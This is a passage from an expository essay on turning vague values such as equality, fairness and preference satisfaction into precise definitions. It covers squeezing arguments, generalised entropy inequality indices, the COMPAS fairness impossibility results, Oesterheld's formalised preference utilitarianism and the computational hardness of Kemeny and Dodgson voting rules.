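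Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, because nobody can deduce them from behaviour alone. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong considers how many an artificial observer would need. If all goes well, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases would teach it enough to learn from psychology papers and novels, which it could otherwise read only as more behaviour. But preferences and biases may be too entangled for that. He thinks paying more because of an irrelevant number is formally very close to having a taste, so examples of one bias may not help the observer recognise another. A commenter suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the woman keeps her dollar in the evening but the next morning wishes she had given it, a bias in either her choice or her later judgement probably explains the difference.

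Her statements are also fallible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. She also has no existing answer to some questions. She can draw on what she already believes to say whether the lapse on a tired day was a mistake. But her concern for equality may never have distinguished between the Gini index and Atkinson's, and in that case her choice between them will be a decision about what to value from now on.

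## Proofs that leave one definition, a family or none

The woman who cares about equality would have nothing to decide if somebody proved her candidate definitions equivalent. In the 1930s, mathematicians proved this for definitions of mechanical calculation, the kind a clerk can carry out with pencil and paper by following instructions, without any insight. They had wanted to know exactly which functions of whole numbers such a clerk could calculate, given unlimited time and paper. At first, everyone could recognise examples, such as long multiplication, but nobody had a definition.

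The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts how several definitions then appeared almost together. Alonzo Church proposed two. One used recursive functions, which mathematicians build from very simple functions by fixed rules, and the other used repeated substitution of symbols. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape. The three definitions look very different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that they pick out the same functions, and later attempts have led to the same class. Kurt Gödel thought it very important that this notion doesn't depend on the formalism one chooses. Description length, by contrast, varies with the programming language.

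The logician Robin Gandy called this the "argument by confluence". It is good evidence, but another logician, Georg Kreisel, asked what rules out a systematic error, since definitions that are all wrong in the same way will still agree. An earlier plausible candidate for the class of functions a clerk can calculate had proved too narrow. Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions in 1923, and five years later Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside that class that a clerk could calculate. Turing also argued directly from the clerk's limitations. For instance, the clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols and can look at only a limited number of squares of paper at once. Turing showed that his machine can do whatever a clerk with those limitations can do.

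### Squeezing an informal notion

*Squeezing arguments* (Smith 2010) sets out Kreisel's method for proving that an informal notion applies to exactly the same things as a precise one. We look for one precise condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal notion and another that is clearly necessary. These conditions can leave cases undecided. For example, a man over seven feet is certainly tall, and a tall man is certainly over five feet, but this doesn't settle the heights in between. If a theorem shows that whatever meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one, no cases are left undecided, and the informal notion and both conditions apply to the same things.

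Kreisel's example was logical validity. Roughly, an argument is valid in virtue of its form if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This is vague because it doesn't settle how large or strange the reinterpretations may be. An argument is clearly valid if it has a derivation in a standard system of logical rules, since each rule is valid. A valid argument also clearly has no counterexample among the whole numbers, because any counterexample would refute it. For the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every argument with no counterexample among the whole numbers has a derivation. So allowing larger or stranger reinterpretations doesn't change which arguments are valid.

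Smith insists that the squeezing argument works only because Kreisel had already refined the notion of validity. People's unrefined ideas of validity conflict. If water is necessarily H₂O, the inference "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" can't lead from truth to falsehood, but it is unclear whether that makes it valid. Some logicians also deny that everything follows from a contradiction, because the conclusion may be irrelevant to the premises. Kreisel's definition settles both questions before the squeezing argument begins, and someone could have settled them differently. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* goes further and argues that such arguments fail to capture any single informal notion of validity.

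Philosophers also disagree about whether a squeeze counts as a proof. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) holds that a link between an intuitive notion and a formal one can only be a thesis, not a theorem. Smith replies that textbooks already contain such theorems, for example that some functions a clerk can calculate are not primitive recursive. In *Squeezing Church’s Thesis Again* (2010), Smith also offers a squeeze for computability itself. Its necessary condition comes from a very generous definition by Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii, which lets a single step rearrange a patch of the workspace as large as a galaxy, as long as the patch size has a fixed limit. It is hard to think of a mechanical method that this definition would exclude, yet it admits only the recursive functions.

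Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, distinguish a squeezing argument's claims of sufficiency and necessity, which rest on informal argument, from the claim that closes the gap, which has a mathematical proof. Even the mathematics depends on which sets exist. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, points out that the completeness theorem fails if the only sets that exist are those a computer could list or check. Anyone persuaded by Kreisel's argument must therefore accept non-computable sets.

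### How far a squeeze gets with equality

Part of the idea of equality passes this kind of test. Suppose income distributions A and B have the same number of people and the same total income. Three definitions of "A is at least as equal as B" are then equivalent. One requires that A can be reached from B by transfers from richer people to poorer ones that leave the giver no poorer than the receiver was. Another requires that A's Lorenz curve is nowhere below B's. The third requires that A is rated at least as highly as B by every judge who adds up a function of each person's income, with each extra dollar worth less than the last. G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya had proved the mathematics behind this by 1934, and Atkinson used it in 1970 to connect Lorenz curves with judgements about welfare.

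By all three definitions, (3, 3, 6) is more equal than (2, 2, 8), since the richest person has given one unit to each of the others. But none of the definitions ranks (2, 2, 8) against (1, 5, 6), because moving from either to the other requires taking from a poorer person to benefit a richer one.

A squeeze also fails when Lorenz curves cross. For one distribution to be more unequal than another, it is sufficient that its Lorenz curve is lower somewhere and higher nowhere, and plausibly necessary that its curve is lower somewhere. When two curves cross, each distribution meets the necessary condition but neither meets the sufficient one. Completing the squeeze would require a proof that curves never cross, but they often do.

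We could avoid the problem by changing the informal notion to "more unequal on any reasonable view", which coincides with the Lorenz ranking if the reasonable views are those of the judges just described. Like Kreisel's tidying of validity, this change is legitimate, but it has a more serious drawback here. Once a logician has fixed the extension of "valid", there is a right answer for every argument in the language, although Church and Turing proved that no mechanical method finds it in every case. The finance minister who adopts the Lorenz ranking, however, has no answer in the cases where she needed one.

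Preference satisfaction is harder to define. One outcome surely satisfies people's preferences better than another if everyone prefers it, and only if someone does. But in nearly every political decision, some people prefer one outcome and some prefer another, so these conditions don't determine which is better. They also leave open whether misinformed preferences count.

### An axiom that leaves a family

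Theorists rank distributions whose curves cross by adding further requirements and working out which indices meet them all. In 1980 the economist Anthony Shorrocks began with the requirement, popular with statisticians, that total inequality in a population divided into groups should be the sum of inequality within the groups and inequality between them. The between-group part is the inequality that would exist if everyone received their group's average income. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the groups' own indices, with weights that depend only on the groups' sizes and average incomes.

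The Gini doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose that in (1, 5, 6) the people with 1 and 6 live in one village and the person with 5 in another. Under the usual decomposition, inequality within the villages contributes 0.139 and inequality between them 0.083, for a total of 0.222, but the Gini of the whole distribution is 0.278. The remaining 0.056 belongs to neither part and arises because the income in the second village falls between the two incomes in the first.

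Shorrocks added several more familiar conditions. The index changes smoothly with incomes, is zero only when everyone has the same, and stays the same when people swap incomes, when someone copies the whole population or when all incomes grow by the same factor. He proved that, apart from multiplication by a constant, only one family of indices meets all these conditions. It is the generalised entropy family, with a parameter α that can be any number:

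GE(α) = [1/(nα(α − 1))] · Σᵢ [(xᵢ/μ)^α − 1], for α ≠ 0 and α ≠ 1

GE(1) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ) · ln(xᵢ/μ), the Theil index

GE(0) = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(μ/xᵢ), the mean logarithmic deviation

The main idea of the proof is that an index that splits up neatly for every possible grouping must be a sum of individual contributions, each depending only on that person's income and on features of the whole population such as the mean. This excludes the Gini, in which a person's contribution depends on rank. If the index must also stay the same when all incomes grow by the same factor, the contributions can only take the form of powers and logarithms.

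We can now apply the Theil index and the mean logarithmic deviation to the earlier income distributions, (2, 2, 8) and (1, 5, 6). Both have a mean of 4, so the incomes are 0.5, 0.5 and 2 times the mean in the first and 0.25, 1.25 and 1.5 times the mean in the second.

| Index | (2, 2, 8) | (1, 5, 6) | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theil | (−0.347 − 0.347 + 1.386)/3 = 0.231 | (−0.347 + 0.279 + 0.608)/3 = 0.180 | (2, 2, 8) |
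| Mean logarithmic deviation | (0.693 + 0.693 − 0.693)/3 = 0.231 | (1.386 − 0.223 − 0.405)/3 = 0.253 | (1, 5, 6) |

The axioms do not settle the old disagreement. For any α below 1, the index ranks distributions with the same mean exactly as Atkinson's does with ε = 1 − α, so the disagreement over α is partly the earlier one over ε. The ranking of this pair therefore changes at an α of about 0.25, which corresponds to the earlier ε of about 0.75.

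The parameter α controls how strongly the index responds to transfers at different income levels. Consider two transfers of one cent, one from someone with an income of 2 to someone with 1, and the other from someone with 20 to someone with 10. The Theil index falls by the same amount in both cases, because it responds to the ratio of the two incomes. The mean logarithmic deviation falls ten times as much for the transfer between the poorer pair, and the index with α = 2 falls ten times as much for the transfer between the richer pair. Choosing α therefore requires a judgment about which transfers should matter most, which Shorrocks's axioms don't settle.

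Atkinson had already argued in 1970 that any index that ranks all distributions contains a judgement about welfare, and that someone who adopts a standard statistic makes that judgement without noticing it. Amartya Sen complained in 1973 that the Theil index was an arbitrary formula with little intuitive sense. Henri Theil had taken it from information theory, where it had nothing to do with rich and poor.

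One more axiom singles out one member of the family. Suppose the government multiplies everyone's income in each village by whatever factor brings the village's average to 4. The distribution becomes about (1.14, 4, 6.86). We might expect the inequality between villages to vanish and the inequality within them to stay the same. This is true of the mean logarithmic deviation, whose between-village part falls from 0.015 to 0 while its within-village part stays at 0.238. The Theil index's between-village part also falls from 0.015 to 0, but its within-village part rises from 0.165 to 0.189, so the total rises from 0.180 to 0.189. The indices differ because they weight the inequality within each group by s · r^α, where s is the group's share of the population and r is its average income divided by the overall mean. This weight is independent of average incomes only when α = 0.

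So anyone who accepts this requirement along with the rest must use the mean logarithmic deviation and count (1, 5, 6) as the more unequal. A statistician who reports how much inequality lies between regions has a good reason to accept it. The woman who minds that some people are much poorer than others may have none, since she doesn't care about regions. She might even reject Shorrocks's original requirement. If a family's poverty is worse for them when they can see richer people in the next village, their contribution to inequality depends on who lives nearby, and no index that adds up separate contributions can reflect this.

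### Definitions that exclude each other

Fairness is a harder case, because several attractive conditions can't all hold. American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, answered that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were accurate and that one followed from the other.

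The argument needs four proportions. The base rate p is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision, v, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The miss rate m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and the false positive rate f is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the tool catches (1 − m)pN of them. These make up a fraction v of everyone with a high-risk rating, so the number of false alarms is (1 − m)pN · (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

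f = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − v)/v] · (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, except in trivial cases. With a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, two groups of 1,000 people look like this:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk rating | 400 | 160 |
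| All with a high-risk rating | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk rating but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

People who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second. If the rating adds twelve months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the first group serve 1.8 months more on average. We could remove this difference by rating more people in the second group as high-risk, until 160 of its 800 non-reoffenders have the rating. But then 160 of the 320 people rated high-risk in that group would reoffend, so the rating would mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group and a 50 per cent chance in the second.

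In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the formula would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. Better programming can't remove this conflict, though a tool can add further disparities.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a rating. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group reoffend, and so on for every score. The second requires that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for non-reoffenders.

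Algebra shows why the three conditions conflict. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of non-reoffenders, the same in both groups. Then p = py + (1 − p)x in each group. For base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, this gives x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, so x = 0 and y = 1, which means the tool must predict perfectly. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates, in which case giving everyone the same score is enough. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

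### A conflict of values or of measures

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. They regard each as a natural notion of fairness, and on that view the theorem reveals a real conflict among things we care about. But Chouldechova warns that fairness is an ethical concept and not a statistical one, so some of the conditions may measure it badly.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that fairness does not require equal false positive rates. In his example, adapted here, two rooms hold 40 people each, and everyone has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, either 75 or 25 per cent. In the first room, 20 people hold each kind. In the second, 8 hold 75 per cent coins and 32 hold 25 per cent coins. We predict heads for everyone with a 75 per cent coin. In the first room we should expect 20 tails, 5 of them from people for whom we predicted heads,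 a false positive rate of 25 per cent. In the second we should expect 26 tails and 2 such mistakes, a rate of about 8 per cent. Yet we judged each person only by her own coin, whichever room she was in, so it is hard to see who could complain. Hedden concluded that his example rules out all the usual statistical conditions for fairness except calibration.

If he is right, the conflict in the theorem is between fairness and some poor measures of it. In 2023, Fabian Beigang proposed a different solution, arguing that the usual measures of precision and error rates also reflect differences between groups that have nothing to do with how the tool treats them. He suggested comparing only people matched on relevant characteristics. With this correction, the measures can be satisfied at the same time.

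Neither argument settles what to do about defendants. A coin's mark is its true chance, but a risk tool learns from arrests, and police who watch one neighbourhood more closely will make more arrests there for the same conduct. Someone may also think that the burden of mistakes should fall equally on both groups, even when nobody has made an unfair prediction. This is a separate value, and it does conflict with using the most accurate estimate for each person. The algebra is the same whether we describe the conflict this way or Hedden's way.

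Impossibility results can also depend on an unquestioned assumption. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group; how the group ranks two options may depend only on how individuals rank those two; and no single voter may always get her way. This rules out one approach to satisfying everyone's preferences, but only if the number of voters is finite. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that a suitable method exists for infinitely many voters. His result might encourage someone who counts an endless series of future generations, but Eastaugh showed that in some infinite societies no computer could carry out any such method, even though it could work out every individual's preferences.

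### Judging axioms instead of definitions

Each of these proofs replaces a choice among definitions with a choice among the conditions we want a definition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about attempts to prove Church's definition of computability from axioms. Such a proof convinces only someone who already believes the axioms describe calculation correctly, and that belief is another unproved thesis of the same kind.

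Still, people may find it easier to judge an axiom than a formula. Few have a view about whether α should be 0 or 1, but many can say whether inequality stays the same when everyone's income doubles. If (2, 2, 8) becomes (4, 4, 16), the ratios stay the same but the gap between rich and poor grows from 6 to 12. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm remarked in the 1970s that people on the left often think inequality has increased in such cases. Anyone who agrees with them has to reject the Gini, Atkinson's index and the whole generalised entropy family. Judging a single pair, such as (2, 2, 8) against (1, 5, 6), could never exclude so much, so a mistake about an axiom does more damage than a mistake about a pair.

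A valid proof can also lead someone to give up an axiom. Suppose the woman accepts all of Shorrocks's conditions and the extra one about villages, and then learns that they imply that (1, 5, 6) is the more unequal distribution. If she is firmly convinced of the opposite, she has to abandon either that conviction or at least one axiom. She can't learn from the proof which to abandon, but she can ask why she accepted each axiom. If she accepted the one about villages only because it made the accounts tidy, she has little reason to give up her conviction for it.

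## When the preferred definition cannot be computed

Someone can prove that only one definition meets their chosen axioms and still be unable to work out what that definition recommends. The instruction to satisfy people's fully informed preferences is hard to apply partly because it is vague. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces much of the vagueness in preference satisfaction with three short equations, but no computer could ever evaluate them.

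### Preferences in a grid of cells

Economists usually begin with a list of people and a utility function for each, but Oesterheld wants to do without the list. If brains obey the same physical laws as everything else, a complete description of the world describes only matter and how it moves, so we still have to decide which parts are agents and what they want.

For simplicity, he replaces real physics with a cellular automaton, which is a collection of cells, each in one of a few states. A fixed rule determines the next states of all the cells from their present states. A structure is a pattern on some finite set of cells. A history is the whole sequence of states over time, and a utility function assigns a number to every possible history.

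The first step attributes utility functions to structures by means of Bayes' rule. The hypothesis is that an imaginary designer chose the structure s, at the time when it exists, in order to maximise the utility function u:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before we look at the structure s, and P(s | u) is the probability that a hypothetical, roughly rational designer with this goal would have picked s. Oesterheld takes the resulting probability as the degree to which the structure has the goal. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommended explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

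This avoids some silly attributions. Disorder increases around every animal, but we don't conclude that animals want disorder. Disorder would increase around almost anything, so a designer who wanted it could have chosen from countless structures and would probably not have chosen an animal.

The second step defines the welfare of a structure in a history h. It is the sum of what all possible utility functions assign to h, weighted by the probabilities from the first step:

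W(s) = Σᵤ P(u | s) × u(h)

The third step adds up the welfare of every structure that exists at every time t:

Total = Σₜ Σₛ W(s)

The better of two histories is the one with the higher total. The sum includes rocks as well as people, because there is no separate test for who counts. However, Oesterheld expects nearly all of a rock's weight to fall on utility functions that give every history the same value, and he regards such functions as irrelevant to any decision.

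To illustrate the first two steps, suppose that only two utility functions are possible. One rewards warmth and takes 3 bits to describe, and the other rewards movement and takes 6. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the priors are in the ratio 1/8 to 1/64. Suppose also that a structure is better suited to movement, with a likelihood of 0.8 for movement and 0.2 for warmth. Multiplying gives 0.2/8 = 0.025 for warmth and 0.8/64 = 0.0125 for movement, so the weights are 2 to 1 in favour of warmth. Changing the programming language could swap the two lengths. The products would then be 0.2/64 = 0.003125 for warmth and 0.8/8 = 0.1 for movement, so the weights would be 32 to 1 in favour of movement.

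The swap changes which history is better for the structure. Let a warm, still history score 1 for warmth and 0 for movement, and a cold, lively one score 0 for warmth and 1 for movement. With the original lengths, the structure's welfare is 0.67 in the warm history and 0.33 in the lively one. With the lengths swapped, the figures are 0.03 and 0.97.

### What the equations leave open

Oesterheld accepts that the prior P(u) is ultimately subjective. He mentions Solomonoff's prior, which favours short descriptions, as the usual candidate. But the equations also require a theory of rational choice, because P(s | u) depends on what a rational designer would pick, and philosophers disagree about what that would be.

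In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected you to leave the second one. Evidential decision theorists leave the thousand, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. A creature that leaves the thousand is well designed for getting rich under the evidential theory but badly designed under the causal theory, so the two theories give different weights to the hypothesis that it wants money.

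The scale of the utility functions is also undecided. Doubling all the numbers in a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but it doubles their influence on a sum. If we triple the numbers for movement in the first version of the example, the lively history scores 1 against 0.67 for the warm one, and the verdict changes again. Oesterheld sets this problem aside in the hope that treating all structures alike makes the result acceptable. He also notes that one could keep all utilities between 0 and 1. But if everyone's best outcome scores 1 and worst outcome 0, someone whom the worst would only mildly disappoint has as much influence as someone it would devastate.

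Finally, infinite sums can depend on the order in which we add them up. Suppose an endless series of structures has welfare 1, −1, 1/2, −1/2, 1/3, −1/3 and so on. Added in that order, the total approaches 0. If we take two of the positive numbers for each negative one,

1 + 1/2 − 1 + 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/2 + …

the total approaches 0.69, although every structure still appears exactly once. A theorem of Bernhard Riemann's shows that a suitable order can make such a series approach any number at all. Oesterheld suggests comparing two histories term by term and adding up the differences, which can yield a verdict even when both totals are infinite. He concedes that the order may still matter in some cases and that some histories may be incomparable.

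So the equations describe a family of definitions, much as Shorrocks's axioms did for inequality, and some of the choices within the family are plainly moral. One such choice is how much a mild preference counts against a strong one, and nobody should make it by picking the scale that is shorter to write down.

### Why no computer can evaluate them

There are uncountably many possible utility functions, so they can't be summed over unless almost all of them have zero weight. Solomonoff's prior has the technical advantage of giving zero weight to every function that no program can compute, which leaves only countably many.

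But the same prior makes the sum incomputable. To find the shortest description of a utility function, we would have to try all the shorter programs and see what each one does. Some never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. A longer search may find a shorter description, but we can't in general know that we have found the shortest. In the example, suppose the 6-bit description of the movement function was only the shortest found so far, and a longer search finds one of 4 bits. The movement function's product rises to 0.8/16 = 0.05, and the weights change from 2 to 1 in favour of warmth to 2 to 1 against it. We couldn't know in advance whether or when such a reversal would happen.

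A simpler prior would not make the sum manageable. A grid of 10 by 10 cells contains 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 non-empty sets of cells, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and each set has a structure at every moment. A computer that examined a billion sets a second would need 40 trillion years to get through one moment. In the real world, we would also have to know the position of every particle and translate the equations into the actual laws of physics.

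Oesterheld points out that this makes his definition hard to evaluate morally as well as numerically. He worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) allows that a thermostat might, to an extremely small degree, prefer a room to be at 22.5 degrees, but suggests that ten million frustrated thermostats matter less than one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. It also considers whether tiny physical processes might outweigh everything else because there are so many of them. A tablespoon of water contains about 10²⁴ chemical bonds. If each bond had a preference that mattered a million-billionth as much as a mouse's, the tablespoon would count for as much as a billion mice.

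Most people would reject a definition with that consequence. Whether Oesterheld's definition has it depends on the weights his equations give to chemical bonds, and nobody can calculate those weights.

### Two ways to count five votes

Voting rules are a more modest attempt to define what a group wants. They start from a known list of people and use only each person's ranking of the options. Suppose three members of a committee rank the candidates A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

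Under the rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. A receives 6 points, B receives 3 + 4 = 7 and C receives 2, so B wins.

John Kemeny's rule of 1959 looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the voters. For each voter and each pair of candidates, a ranking incurs one disagreement if it puts the pair in the opposite order. Three members prefer A to B, three prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C, which gives these totals:

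| Ranking | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 |
| B, C, A | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
| A, C, B | 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 |
| C, A, B | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 |

Kemeny's rule elects A. The two rules differ because the minority ranks C between B and A, so under Borda's rule each minority voter gives B two more points than A, while each majority voter gives A only one more than B. If C withdrew, A would win under both rules, by three votes to two.

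It isn't obvious which candidate the committee wants when a majority ranks A first but nobody ranks B last. Each definition of what the committee wants can be stated in one sentence, and each has theorems in its favour. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, report that Kemeny's rule is the only rule for producing rankings that satisfies three conditions: it treats all candidates alike; it puts first any candidate who would beat every other in a two-way contest; and when two groups of voters separately arrive at the same ranking, it gives that ranking for the two groups together. If each vote is a fallible guess at some true order of merit, Kemeny's rule also finds the order most likely to be true. But Brandt and colleagues add that Borda's rule may then be better at identifying the single best candidate.

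The rules differ enormously in how much work they require. To apply Borda's, we add up points. To apply Kemeny's directly, we compare every possible ranking with the votes, and m candidates have m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 rankings:

| Candidates | Rankings | Time at a billion rankings per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | Well under a second |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.004 seconds |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 77 years |
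| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 8 million billion years |

Someone with no settled view about A and B could choose Borda's rule for this reason alone, at least if she expected elections with many candidates.

### How hard it is to find a winner

A problem with many possibilities isn't necessarily hard, because there may be a clever way to avoid checking them all. For some voting rules, though, there is strong evidence that no fast method exists.

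The first result concerned a rule proposed in 1876 by Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematics tutor who wrote as Lewis Carroll. A candidate who beats every other in two-way contests should win, but there may be no such candidate, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Dodgson proposed electing whoever comes closest, meaning the candidate who needs the fewest swaps between neighbours in the voters' rankings to beat everyone. That number of swaps is the candidate's score. In the committee, A scores 0. B scores 1, since she would beat A if one member of the majority swapped the two. C scores 4. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra call the system "compellingly beautiful" in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*.

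*Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proved that finding Dodgson's winner is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. For example, a list of four swaps proves that C's score is at most 4. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP, including scheduling and packing problems for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but no one has proved it.

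To show that a problem is NP-hard, you translate a known NP-hard problem into it. Bartholdi and colleagues used the puzzle of deciding whether you can choose from many overlapping groups of three people so that each person is in exactly one chosen group. They turned every such puzzle into an election in which finding the winner would solve the puzzle.

Brandt and colleagues describe a similar proof for Kemeny's rule. It starts with the problem of scheduling tasks under demands of the form "this one before that one". Some demands conflict, and the problem is to find the smallest number we must drop to get a consistent schedule. Each such problem corresponds to an election with only four voters, in which every task and every demand is a candidate. Each demand we must drop adds two to the smallest possible number of disagreements. So Kemeny's rule is hard to apply even with four voters, provided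 there are many candidates. With two voters it is trivial, because either voter's own ranking will do. The case of three voters was still open when the handbook appeared.

Bartholdi and colleagues concluded that Dodgson's scheme "can be impractical". In Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi calls it a "delicious paradox" that a winner's term of office might expire before anyone could establish that he had won. This difficulty is an objection to using the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule gives the wrong winner.

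They also suggested that there might be "impracticality theorems", which would show that every fair voting scheme sometimes requires excessive computation. The facts about Kemeny's rule already amount to one. Only his rule satisfies the three conditions, and finding its verdict is NP-hard, so anyone who insists on all three has to accept a rule that is probably intractable. That is a reason to give up one of the conditions. There was no such reason to give up any of Shorrocks's axioms, since every index in his family is easy to compute.

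Computational difficulty can also be an advantage. In a companion paper, *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), Bartholdi and colleagues presented a voting rule whose winner is easy to find, but under which a dishonest voter faces an NP-complete problem in working out how to exploit her knowledge of the other votes. So anyone who counts computational difficulty against a rule should say whether it hinders the people finding the winner or a voter trying to manipulate the result.

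Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, later determined exactly how hard it is to find the winner under Dodgson's rule. We could do it quickly if we could submit a single list of NP questions and receive all the answers at once. With n voters and m candidates, no candidate needs more than (m − 1)n swaps to reach the top of every ranking, so we would ask whether each candidate's score is at most 1, at most 2, and so on up to that number. For the committee, this takes 30 questions. The paper also proves that finding the winner is as hard as any problem we could solve quickly with such a list.

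A list of swaps can prove that a candidate's score is low, but she wins only if no rival's score is lower. Unless computer scientists are wrong about NP, there is in general no short proof of this. A losing candidate who doubts the result may therefore have no practical way to check it, even with the winner's help.

### What small elections and approximations allow

These results concern the worst case as elections grow without limit. Five candidates have only 120 possible rankings, few enough to compare by hand in an afternoon. Tractability thus depends on the size of the cases as well as the definition, and a committee that never has more than ten candidates has no computational reason to avoid Kemeny's rule.

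Better methods let us compute Kemeny rankings for more candidates. If we remove the top candidate from a Kemeny ranking, the rest is a Kemeny ranking of the others. We can therefore start with small groups of candidates and build up, which for 20 candidates means handling about a million groups instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. Dodgson's rule also becomes easy to compute when the candidates can be placed on a single line, such as from left to right, so that every voter likes candidates less the further they are in either direction from her favourite.

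Caragiannis and colleagues describe a shortcut for Dodgson's rule that shows when its answer is certain. It goes through the votes one by one. If our candidate is still losing to the person directly above her in a vote, we swap the two, and we make at most one swap per vote. If she ends up beating everyone, the number of swaps must be her true score, since each swap closed a gap that she had to close anyway. Otherwise the method gives no definite answer. With m candidates and n voters, the share of elections in which this happens for any candidate is less than

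2(m² − m) × e^(−n/8m²)

For five candidates and 2,000 voters, that is less than 1 in 500. The guarantee assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely, which is rarely true of real electorates.

Other methods are always fast but only approximately right. Ordering the candidates by Borda's points gives at most five times as many disagreements as Kemeny's ranking, and a more elaborate method lowers the factor to 4/3. But a ranking with few disagreements can still have the wrong winner. In the committee, Borda's order B, A, C has five disagreements, only 25 per cent more than the best possible order's four, but it has a different winner. Caragiannis and colleagues give a more extreme example for Dodgson's rule. If the true scores are 10, 11 and 12, a method that never overstates a score by more than a factor of two could return 18, 16 and 14, which reverses the order.

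Anyone approximating a value should therefore ask what the approximation is close to. An index of inequality that is always within 1 per cent of the Gini could still rank two countries in the opposite order if their Gini values are nearly equal. This does little harm if nearly equal values mean nearly equal importance, but in an election a difference of one disagreement can decide who takes office.

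### A standard that nobody can apply

A defender of an intractable definition can reply that it was never meant as a method for making decisions. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales argued that act utilitarianism can be a correct account of what makes acts right even if it is useless as a procedure for choosing them. Oesterheld likewise says that his definition is not a decision procedure for human beings, or for anyone less capable than R. M. Hare's "archangels", imaginary beings with superhuman powers of thought.

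Chess shows why it can be reasonable to keep a definition that cannot be computed. The best move in a position is the one that leads to the best result if both sides then play perfectly. No one can work this out for the opening position, so players rely on rules of thumb such as controlling the centre. The definition is still correct, and it explains what the rules of thumb are for. If a player shows that an advance in the centre loses by force, players set the rule aside in that position.

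Tractability is not evidence that an ethical principle is true, because even if there is a moral truth, nothing guarantees that people or computers can work it out quickly. Tractability also doesn't clearly favour one school of ethics over another. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examined problems from consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, and found that most become intractable in all three.

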